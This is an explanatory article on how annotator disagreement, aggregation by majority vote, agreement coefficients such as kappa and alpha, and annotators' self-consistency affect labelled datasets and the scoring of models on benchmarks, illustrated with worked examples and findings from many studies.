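# Annotator confidence, disagreement and self-consistency in labelled datasets, and their effect on benchmark scores

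## How many judgements become one label

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, or items, to which people have attached answers. An item might be a comment, an image or a pair of sentences. The people who supply the answers are called annotators, and they work from written guidelines that define the possible labels and usually illustrate them. Researchers use labelled datasets to train and test models. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed test set and a fixed scoring method, which allow different models to be compared. Most benchmarks hold one correct answer per item, called the gold label, although several annotators may have judged the item and disagreed.

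Aggregation turns several answers into one, usually by majority vote, where the label that most annotators chose becomes the gold label. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes an early large case, the SNLI corpus. Each item is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second is definitely true given the first (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people labelled the pair after its author. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. In one pair, the first sentence mentions a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the second a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral.

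All five people agreed on 58.3% of the 56,951 pairs that went through this check. On 2.0%, no label reached three votes, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of their experiments. On the remaining 40% or so, at least one of the five chose a different label from the one recorded as correct. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), benchmarks for this task still typically use a majority vote among three to five annotators.

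Majority vote is easy to run, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) calls it a strong baseline against more elaborate methods. It assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and that their errors are random. When a minority of annotators reads an item in a different but valid way, majority vote discards their reading along with the mistakes.

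### One comment, five annotators

In an invented example, someone comments on a colleague's video, "Nice talk. Did your mum make the slides?" Five annotators decide whether the comment is offensive. Each gives a first-choice label and a confidence rating, and may add a second-choice label if the other answer could also be right.

| Annotator | First choice | Confidence | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
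| Ana | offensive | 55% | not offensive |
| Ben | offensive | 60% | not offensive |
| Chloe | offensive | 90% | none |
| Dev | not offensive | 95% | none |
| Ewa | not offensive | 90% | none |

If the dataset's makers release only the majority label, the item is labelled "offensive", the same label as a comment that all five found offensive. A model that answers "not offensive" gives the same answer as Dev and Ewa but gets no credit. Majority labels hide many such splits in real data. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge each one for sexism. The three disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. About 43% of the comments with the majority label "sexist" got it by a vote of two to one.

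Releasing the 60/40 split preserves the disagreement. The split is a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible label instead of a single answer, and it lets users distinguish this comment from the unanimous ones. It does not record who voted which way, so users can't tell whether Dev and Ewa found this particular comment harmless or find nearly everything harmless.

To settle that, a user needs the raw labels, meaning each annotator's label for every item, with an identifier linking each person's labels. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, one Moroccan annotator called 33.2% of the comments sexist and another called 55.3% of the same comments sexist. Raw labels also allow anyone to recover the vote split, try a different aggregation rule or calculate an agreement coefficient, but they don't distinguish Ana's vote from Chloe's.

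Counting confidence ratings or second choices would change the invented comment's label from "offensive" to "not offensive". Two of the three annotators who voted "offensive" were unsure, while both who voted "not offensive" were confident. If each rating counts as a probability, the five annotators put the chance of "offensive" at 0.55, 0.60, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.10, an average of 0.44. Counting second choices gives the same result, since four of the five accept "not offensive" as a possible answer and only three accept "offensive". Taking the ratings at face value is a strong assumption, because people may overstate how sure they are, and there are more careful ways to turn confidence into soft labels. But the example shows that a majority can vote for one label while the group leans, on balance, towards the other.

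### Scoring a model against the gold label

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label, so 80 matches in 100 items give 0.80. It can overstate how well a model performs when one label is rare. If 90 of 100 comments are harmless, a model that always answers "not offensive" has an accuracy of 0.90 but finds none of the offensive comments.

Macro-F1 guards against this by scoring each label separately. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items with that gold label that the model identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all labels. The model that always answers "not offensive" has an F1 of 0.95 on that label and 0 on the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Opitz (2024),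 in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that the name is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the labels before combining them. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

Many models also attach a probability to their answer. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answer is right: of ten answers given with confidence 0.7, seven should be correct. The common summary is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

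ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9, four of them right, and five with confidence 0.6, two of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as still the most common measure, though the choice of bins affects the result. A low error also does not prove that a model is skilled. In an example from Pavlovic's *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a model answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats, and has a calibration error of zero.

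All of these measures treat the gold label as the truth, so a model can score badly for matching the annotators' split on contested items. If annotators split 60/40 towards "offensive" on each of ten comments, and a model answers "offensive" with confidence 0.6 every time, its confidence matches their split exactly. But all ten answers agree with the gold labels, so its accuracy is 1.0 and its calibration error is 0.4. Pavlovic therefore doubts that an aggregated label is a good target for calibration when annotators disagree a lot.

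Models with similar macro-F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. On Bazaid and Zubiaga's combined test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and AraBERT, a much smaller Arabic model that they trained on the majority labels, scored 0.771. But across the test sets, false alarms made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, against 42–58% for AraBERT and a second model of its kind. GPT-5.6 Terra erred most often on comments that one of three annotators had called sexist, and the smaller models on comments that two of three had. All three models erred more often on contested comments (30–45%) than on unanimous ones (9–23%). Many of the counted errors therefore match the label a minority of annotators gave, and someone choosing a moderation tool would want to know whether that minority had called the comments sexist or not.

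In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) made the general case against scoring models on a single correct label per item. They argue that more than one answer is often correct, and that even when only one is, annotators disagree so commonly that it is hard to establish. They trace disagreement to the annotator, the item and the occasion, since the same person may answer differently at another time. As a comparison, they point to machine translation, where researchers long ago stopped expecting one correct output and use metrics that accept several reference translations. For labelling tasks, they suggest comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human labels, or its predictions with each annotator's answers.

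Some researchers had proposed testing only on items with high agreement. Basile and colleagues object that this discards information and raises scores by hiding how hard the task is. Their objection depends on the disagreement being informative. If two out of five annotators misread the instructions, for example, discarding their votes removes no useful information.

### One reading or many

Whether a split vote is informative depends partly on what the project set out to collect. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. In descriptive labelling, they give their own views, as in a detailed survey.

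Suppose the five annotators of the invented comment work for a platform that removes offensive comments under a written policy. The policy is meant to give one answer, so a three-to-two vote means something is wrong. Either some annotators misapplied the policy and need retraining, or the policy fails to cover jokes about people's mothers and needs rewriting. If the annotators instead work for a researcher who wants to know what people find offensive, their disagreement is part of the answer. A majority vote would remove the information that two in five saw no offence.

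Röttger and colleagues tested how far instructions can move annotators from giving personal opinions to applying a shared standard. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was 74% in the descriptive group, 94% in the prescriptive group and 73% in the control group. The short definition did not raise agreement, so a project that gives annotators little more than that is in effect collecting personal opinions, whatever its makers intend. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets in the field fall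 between the two approaches, so their labels neither follow one standard nor represent a range of views.

The 94% shows that guidelines can make people apply the same rule, but not that the rule is good. Whoever writes the guidelines decides whose view of hatefulness the benchmark uses.

Descriptive labelling is a kind of survey, and five people are a very small sample. If 40% of a population would call a comment offensive, five people drawn at random from it will return an "offensive" majority about 32% of the time. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 new labels for each of a set of sentence pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had backed the majority label. For one pair, annotators judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence that makes the same claim about technological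 advances in general. Of the 100 new annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction, a much larger majority than three votes in five would suggest.

### Variation and plain error

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the descriptive side its most widely used term, "human label variation". It means plausible variation between annotators' labels, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion or the existence of several right answers. It excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. In one of Plank's examples, a person asked whether everything is OK replies that they are just mad at their agent, which an annotator could fairly read as a yes or as a no. Plank argues that this variation affects how researchers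 should build datasets, train models and test them, and concedes that telling it apart from error is an unsolved problem.

Some of the apparent variation in labels may be carelessness. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having annotators review their own and each other's work. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They rejected 11% of their own explanations. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one label was no longer supported by anyone who had given it. The concern is therefore serious, but variation remained after the check, with the average number of different labels per item falling only from 1.76 to 1.50.

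Neither figure applies to datasets in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from pairs that had already divided annotators. An annotator who rejects their earlier label after reading three other people's reasoning may also have changed their mind rather than corrected a slip.

Bazaid and Zubiaga provide a different kind of evidence against carelessness being the main cause of disagreement. They hid 450 comments with clear-cut answers among the rest, and their annotators got 98.3% of these right on average while still disagreeing on a third of the dataset. This suggests that attentive people can disagree that often, though accuracy on clear-cut comments doesn't show how carefully they judged the borderline ones.

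*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out two formal models of an item's true label. In the traditional model, item j has one true label, μⱼ, and every departure from it is error. In the alternative, each annotator i has their own true label for the item, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how that person reads it. For example, two people may apply different thresholds to "You're being ridiculous", so that one always finds it offensive and the other never does, and under the second model neither is mistaken. Error is still possible under both models, because a tired annotator can give a label that they don't themselves believe is right.

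Chew and colleagues reanalysed the second-round judgements from VariErr and concluded that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one, but their results are mixed. The largest source of variation was how strict each judge was (variance 1.16), followed by the item (0.94), which is what a single truth with some hard items would produce. The tendency of particular pairs of annotators to accept each other's reasoning, which the researchers treat as the hallmark of human label variation, accounted for much less (0.23). The data come from four people and one task, and the researchers present the result as evidence for human label variation, not proof.

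Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further than Plank's original paper and argue that datasets should preserve variation in labels as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compare chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The argument from values doesn't depend on that fraction, but it applies only to legitimate disagreement, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge nobody can yet reliably separate from mistakes.

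## Agreement between annotators

Dataset makers usually summarize the agreement between their annotators as a single number. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers average it over every pair. The five people who judged the invented comment about the slides form ten pairs, four of which agree, so agreement on that comment is 40%.

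Percentage agreement is hard to compare between datasets because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two people who guess at random agree on about half of yes-or-no items, but only about a fifth of items with five possible labels. Most researchers therefore use a coefficient that corrects for chance. The common ones equal 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and less than 0 when they agree less often.

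### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same items:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two annotators' rates of using each label and adding the products gives pₑ. If each annotator labels half of the comments toxic and half non-toxic, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for several annotators. If an item has n labels, of which nⱼ are for label j, the agreement on that item is

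Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

and pₒ is the average over all items. For chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels and adds up the squared share of each label. Every item needs the same number of labels. Klie and colleagues add in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that the measure assumes a random draw of annotators for each item, so it does not suit projects where the same people label everything.

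Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to count disagreement. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. On a rating scale, a common choice is the squared difference, so a 5 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16. Alpha uses whatever pairs of labels exist, so annotators can skip items as long as enough items have two or more labels.

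James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide published in March, compares more than a dozen agreement measures. These four differ as follows:

| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Graded scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | two, or an average over pairs | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | several, with equal numbers per item | no | no |
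| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | yes | yes |

The weighted version of Cohen's kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 against a 5.

### Rare labels

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as toxic or not in each of two datasets, and agree on 92 in both. Toxic comments are common in one dataset and rare in the other.

| | Toxic is common | Toxic is rare |
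|---|---|---|
| Both say toxic | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first says toxic | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says toxic | 4 | 4 |
| Both say not toxic | 46 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the second dataset, each annotator labels 6 comments toxic and 94 not toxic. Two people assigning labels at random at those rates would be expected to agree on 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the comments. The annotators agree only 3.3 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 11.3, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Alpha gives the same values to two decimal places.

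The low figure reflects a weakness in the labels. Of the six comments that the first annotator called toxic, the second called only two toxic. The 92% agreement comes almost entirely from harmless comments. This matters for a benchmark that tests whether models find toxic comments, because the two annotators disagreed on most of the comments that either of them called toxic.

The low kappa is also unstable. If the second annotator changes one label, so that both annotators call three comments toxic instead of two, kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.42. The same change in the first dataset raises it only from 0.84 to 0.86.

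Some researchers treat the drop as a fault in kappa, often called the kappa paradox, and switch to another coefficient. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, reported prevalence-adjusted kappa because validators found nearly all translations into Hinglish acceptable. For k possible labels, this coefficient is (k × pₒ − 1) / (k − 1). The formula gives 0.84 for both toxic-comment datasets. It depends only on percentage agreement and the number of labels, so it cannot reveal that annotators disagree about the rare label. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91 for the dataset with rare toxic comments and 0.84 for the other.

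Some samples contain too few rare labels for any coefficient to be informative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), raters graded the form of legal summaries. Their ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. A value like this arises when nearly every rating is the same mark and the raters never agree on a different one. The raters saw hardly any badly written summaries, so the value doesn't show that they would disagree about one. A table of counts like the one above, or an agreement figure for each label, is more informative than a different coefficient.

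### How datasets report agreement

Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. They found agreement measures in 156 papers. The datasets' makers gave the number without interpretation in 52% of cases. In another 27% they described it in their own words, and some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". About 11% of the 156 papers reported only percentage agreement. Some reported Cohen's kappa for items with more than two labels, and seven used correlation, which measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together. Correlation can be perfect even when two annotators never agree, for example if one always scores two points higher than the other.

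Only 16% of cases cited a published scale for interpreting the agreement coefficient. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, labels 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Klie and colleagues advise against such scales because the boundaries are arbitrary. The toxic-comment annotators agreed 92% of the time in both datasets, but their agreement would be rated "almost perfect" in one and "fair" in the other. Under Krippendorff's stricter rule, labels with an alpha below 0.667 are unreliable. Most alpha values in the survey are below that threshold.

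Many of the figures also come from small samples. Where dataset makers measured agreement on only part of their data, the median sample was 200 items, and no paper gave a confidence interval. These counts come from papers at leading venues up to 2022, so they may make the field's practice look better than it is. A single researcher coded all the papers, so there is no agreement figure for the survey's own coding.

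James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient, to show how much the value might have differed if the researchers had drawn other items of the same kind. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap. Researchers draw thousands of new samples from the labelled items, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, then recalculate the coefficient for each sample and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. By the standard large-sample formula, the interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.95 for the common-toxic dataset and from about −0.07 to 0.65 for the rare-toxic dataset. The second interval includes zero, so those 100 comments can't show whether the annotators agree better than chance.

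Some recent papers report intervals for their agreement scores. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), each pair of annotators judged 40 articles in common. One pair had a kappa of 0.47 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which covers "slight" to "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

Klie and colleagues suggest labelling at least 500 items more than once, which gives a margin of about 0.05 either side of a coefficient of 0.8. More items are needed when a label is rare, because 500 would leave a margin of about 0.16 with toxic comments as rare as in the example above.

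James also asks researchers to choose a measure that fits their data and to report how common each label is, how they assigned annotators to items and how they handled missing labels. James wants them to look for patterns in the disagreement, for example between groups of annotators, and to show readers some ambiguous cases. Klie and colleagues want researchers to use percentage agreement rarely and never alone, while James considers it a useful baseline to report beside a chance-corrected coefficient. James's approach has a practical advantage, because a reader who has both pₒ and kappa can calculate pₑ and see how skewed the labels were.

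### Does low agreement mean bad data?

Low agreement between annotators sometimes comes from a problem with the labels themselves. In the pilot study for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human and model raters labelled whether research questions had since been answered. The kappa between the two humans was only 0.17. The researchers concluded that the labels were at fault and planned a new version with fewer options and criteria that raters can check.

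In the same study, two leading language models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other, although neither agreed reliably with the humans. Comparing only the models would have made the labels seem fairly dependable, but raters can also agree because they share a bias. James points out that high agreement can also come from oversimplified guidelines, or from tight deadlines that push annotators towards superficial judgements.

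A project should also expect that agreement may be low when it collects people's own views, as in the descriptive labelling of Röttger and colleagues. Higher agreement would not make these answers a better record of opinion.

Annotators who often disagree can still produce good labels together, even when every disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose that half of all comments are toxic and that each annotator labels 70% of comments correctly, making mistakes independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time and gives a kappa of 0.16. But a majority vote of five such annotators is right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen is right 95% of the time.

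Kappa between individuals therefore understates the reliability of an aggregated label. James describes a measure called k-rater reliability, which compares the combined labels of whole panels. Two separate panels of five from this example would agree with a kappa of 0.45. This gain depends on annotators making independent mistakes. If most annotators misread the same sarcastic comment, adding more of them makes the panel more likely to choose the wrong label.

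### Is agreement a ceiling for models?

Many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as an upper limit on model performance. They reasoned that if two people agree on only 58% of items, no model can agree with either of them more often than that. In 2015, Hill and colleagues built a new test of word similarity, SimLex-999, partly because models had already reached this supposed limit on older tests.

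A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If two annotators each choose correctly between two labels 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other 58% of the time. A model that always gives the right label agrees with each of them 70% of the time, because the annotator's mistakes are the only source of disagreement.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. In the first simulation, each item was a number, and both annotators were more likely to label higher numbers positive. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. Over 100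 runs, its kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators. The average F1 scores were 0.67 and 0.58 respectively. Because both annotators followed the same rule, the result also applies to one person labelling the items twice.

The model was trained on noisy labels, but the noise went in both directions and largely cancelled out over 1,000 items. The model could therefore give the more likely label every time, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one.

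The model had an advantage in this first simulation because it had access to everything that influenced the annotators. In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied four conditions: how consistent the annotators were, how far their thresholds for a positive label differed, how much relevant information the model lacked, and whether the model's answers were noisy too. The model outperformed the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions it lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

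These simple simulations show that models can exceed the ceiling, but they don't show how often real models do. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, who found 20 real systems in six papers that did. A recent example is *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), in which two people and a panel of language models coded 100 results from tests of eight models. On the study's most important distinction, kappa was 0.68 between the two people, while the panel's kappa was 0.71 with one of them and 0.81 with the other. With 100 items, the gap between 0.68 and 0.71 could easily be due to chance. On the full set of categories, agreement between the two people was 0.56, while the panel's agreement was 0.55 with one of them and 0.82 with the other.

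Low agreement is still a sign that models may score poorly. Across the runs of the first simulation, annotator agreement and model performance had a correlation of 0.48. Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation is one reason people still believe agreement sets a ceiling on model performance.

The upper limit on a model's accuracy depends on what the benchmark counts as correct. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, calculates this limit for a model scored against one annotator drawn at random. The model does best by always giving the most common label for each item, so its highest possible accuracy on an item is that label's share of the population. If people split 60/40 on a comment, the limit is 60%. Two people drawn at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

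If pⱼ is the share of people who choose label j, two random people agree with probability Σ pⱼ², which never exceeds the largest pⱼ. The largest pⱼ is also the best accuracy a model can expect against one random person's label, so the best possible model will at least match the percentage agreement. The limit is different for a majority vote. With a 60/40 split, a model that always gives the more popular label will match a single annotator 60% of the time and the majority vote of five annotators 68% of the time.

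The lowest achievable error on a real dataset is hard to estimate with only a few labels per item, since three annotators may agree on a comment that a quarter of people would label differently. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, with about 3.4 annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, estimates of this limit ran from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The main classifier had an error of 39%, so it may have reached the limit, or a third of its errors may have been avoidable. The claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was the weaker one that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

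*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compares individual annotators with the aggregated labels. It uses their average agreement as an estimated upper bound for models, though the researchers warn that a model may exceed it. The average is, in effect, the score a typical person would get on the benchmark, so it is useful to report beside a model's score as long as it isn't presented as a maximum.

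### The same items with a different question

An agreement coefficient depends on the items, the people who labelled them and the question they answered. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, changed the question and kept the rest fixed. They took 720 items, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, from a dataset that Anthropic had released for training chatbots on human preferences. Each item has a conversation and two possible replies.

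The annotators were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions about "quality". Each worked on 40 conversations, and two people labelled each item. In one task they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both replies, chose the better one or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. The same people did both tasks on the same items at different times, with the order reshuffled.

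Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that annotators agree more on comparisons than on ratings, although many developers collect comparisons because they expect this. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. To measure agreement on both in the same way, they also converted each annotator's two ratings into a preference for the higher-rated reply. Annotators' preferences matched on 54% of items when derived from ratings (kappa 0.38) and on 59% when annotators compared the replies directly (kappa 0.40).

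Although these totals are similar, annotators disagreed about different items when rating than when comparing. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous when two annotators were at least three points apart, which happened for 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two ambiguous sets was only 0.25, compared with about 0.11 expected for unrelated sets of those sizes. The size of the disagreement on an item in one task correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. The labels also changed between tasks, with an annotator's ratings implying the same preference as their own direct comparison only 60% of the time.

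Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Removing the items that people disputed in the rating task would have left most of those they disputed in the comparison task. But the study did not have people repeat the same task, and annotators also change their answers when the question stays the same. Some of the 40% of preferences that changed would probably have changed without a new format, and so would some of the set of disputed items.

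## Annotators' agreement with themselves, and what causes disagreement

Researchers use a test-retest design to measure how much an annotator's labels change when the question stays the same. Annotators label some items, wait, and label them again without seeing their earlier answers. The share of items that a person labels the same way both times is their intra-annotator agreement, or self-agreement. Researchers can also calculate kappa and alpha by treating one person's two passes as if they came from two people.

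Annotators' measured self-consistency depends on which items they label again. A random sample shows how consistent annotators are across the whole dataset. A sample of disputed items is more useful for studying the causes of disagreement, but it makes annotators look less consistent than they usually are.

Projects also differ in who repeats annotations. EffiARA, a framework for running annotation projects, can give every annotator some of their own items to label again. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project with a single annotator, who marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents reuse stock phrases, so the annotator could compare decisions made weeks or months apart on the same wording, and more than 99% matched. The annotator treats this as an upper bound, because consistency is easiest on repeated wording.

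### How long to wait

If Ana sees the comment about the slides again after ten minutes, she may remember calling it offensive and repeat her answer without thinking it over. Her self-agreement would then partly reflect her memory. A longer gap makes this less likely, and two studies found that self-agreement falls as the gap grows.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, measured self-agreement among annotators who linked the words of Chinese sentences to their English translations. The F1 score between the two passes was 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to rate words and short phrases on a nine-point scale for how positive or negative they are. They showed 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days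 apart. People changed 37% of their ratings of these terms, and changed them more often after longer gaps.

Most of these changes were small, averaging 1.27 points, and they largely cancelled out when Kiritchenko and Mohammad combined people's answers. Twenty people rated each term. When the researchers randomly split the ratings into two halves and ranked the terms by their average rating in each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. So a dataset's average scores can be dependable even though individual annotators often change their ratings by a point.

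Neither study shows why agreement falls over time. Annotators may forget their first answers, or their standards may gradually change. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts interviewed two annotators after they had rated 250 texts for a second time, four months after the first. Both recognised some texts, such as a news story about a house fire, but neither remembered their earlier scores. A gap that long probably removes most of the effect of memory, but it also gives people more time to change their views.

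Few projects run a retest. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, though the measure is irrelevant to many of the others. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation and only one was about abusive language. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the time between passes. In most of the rest, annotators repeated the items in the same session, when memory is likely to help most. The papers that gave a reason for the retest usually mentioned quality control, and none considered that inconsistency might be informative.

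### Disputed items, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest on four tasks. Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). For each task, the researchers took 50 items from an existing dataset, choosing ones the original annotators had disagreed on. Thirty people from a crowdwork platform began the study, and the results come from the 16 who completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

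| Task | Possible labels | Agreement between two people | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about a quarter of their answers. An earlier hate speech study by some of the same researchers, on the same platform and with a similar gap, produced a very similar figure.

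In the last two columns, two annotators gave different labels 33.3% of the time, and one annotator gave a different label two weeks later 25.8% of the time. These rates would be equal if all annotators had the same chance of choosing each label for an item and chose afresh each time. The gap of 7.5 percentage points, less than a quarter of the disagreement between annotators, is therefore a rough estimate of how much comes from lasting differences between people.

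That gap is 14 points for entailment and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected social tasks, such as judging offensiveness, to be more subjective than linguistic ones, such as entailment, and their results did not support this. They suggest that the offensive-language and reference items were easier, because agreement of both kinds was higher on those tasks. But those are also the tasks with only two labels, where people match more often by chance, so the percentages alone can't show which items were harder.

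The 25.8% probably overstates how often annotators contradict themselves in general, because it comes from items that divided the original annotators. One person is likely to waver on such items too, and a random sample would contain far fewer of them. Self-agreement also varies within a single task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in descriptions of video clips, then marked 90 of the descriptions again. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but only 0.19 for a missing name. Each estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few dozen cases at most, but the range is wide enough to make a single figure for the whole task misleading.

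### Wavering on close calls

Studies of moral judgement allow a direct comparison between disputed and undisputed items. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered features such as the years of life each patient would gain and how long they had been waiting. The larger of the two studies ran ten sessions over two weeks, and 52 people completed enough of them to be included in the analysis. Each session contained 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers varied the order of the features and swapped the patients from left to right to make the repeats harder to recognise.

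For three of the repeated pairs, almost everyone favoured the same patient, and participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided participants, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any repeated pair.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Abercrombie and colleagues, because they count how often people made their usual choice and not how often two answers matched. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give matching answers on two occasions 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. On that basis, people wavered about as much over disputed kidney cases as the crowdworkers did over disputed texts. (The same arithmetic in reverse gives the flip probabilities with which researchers can correct benchmark scores.)

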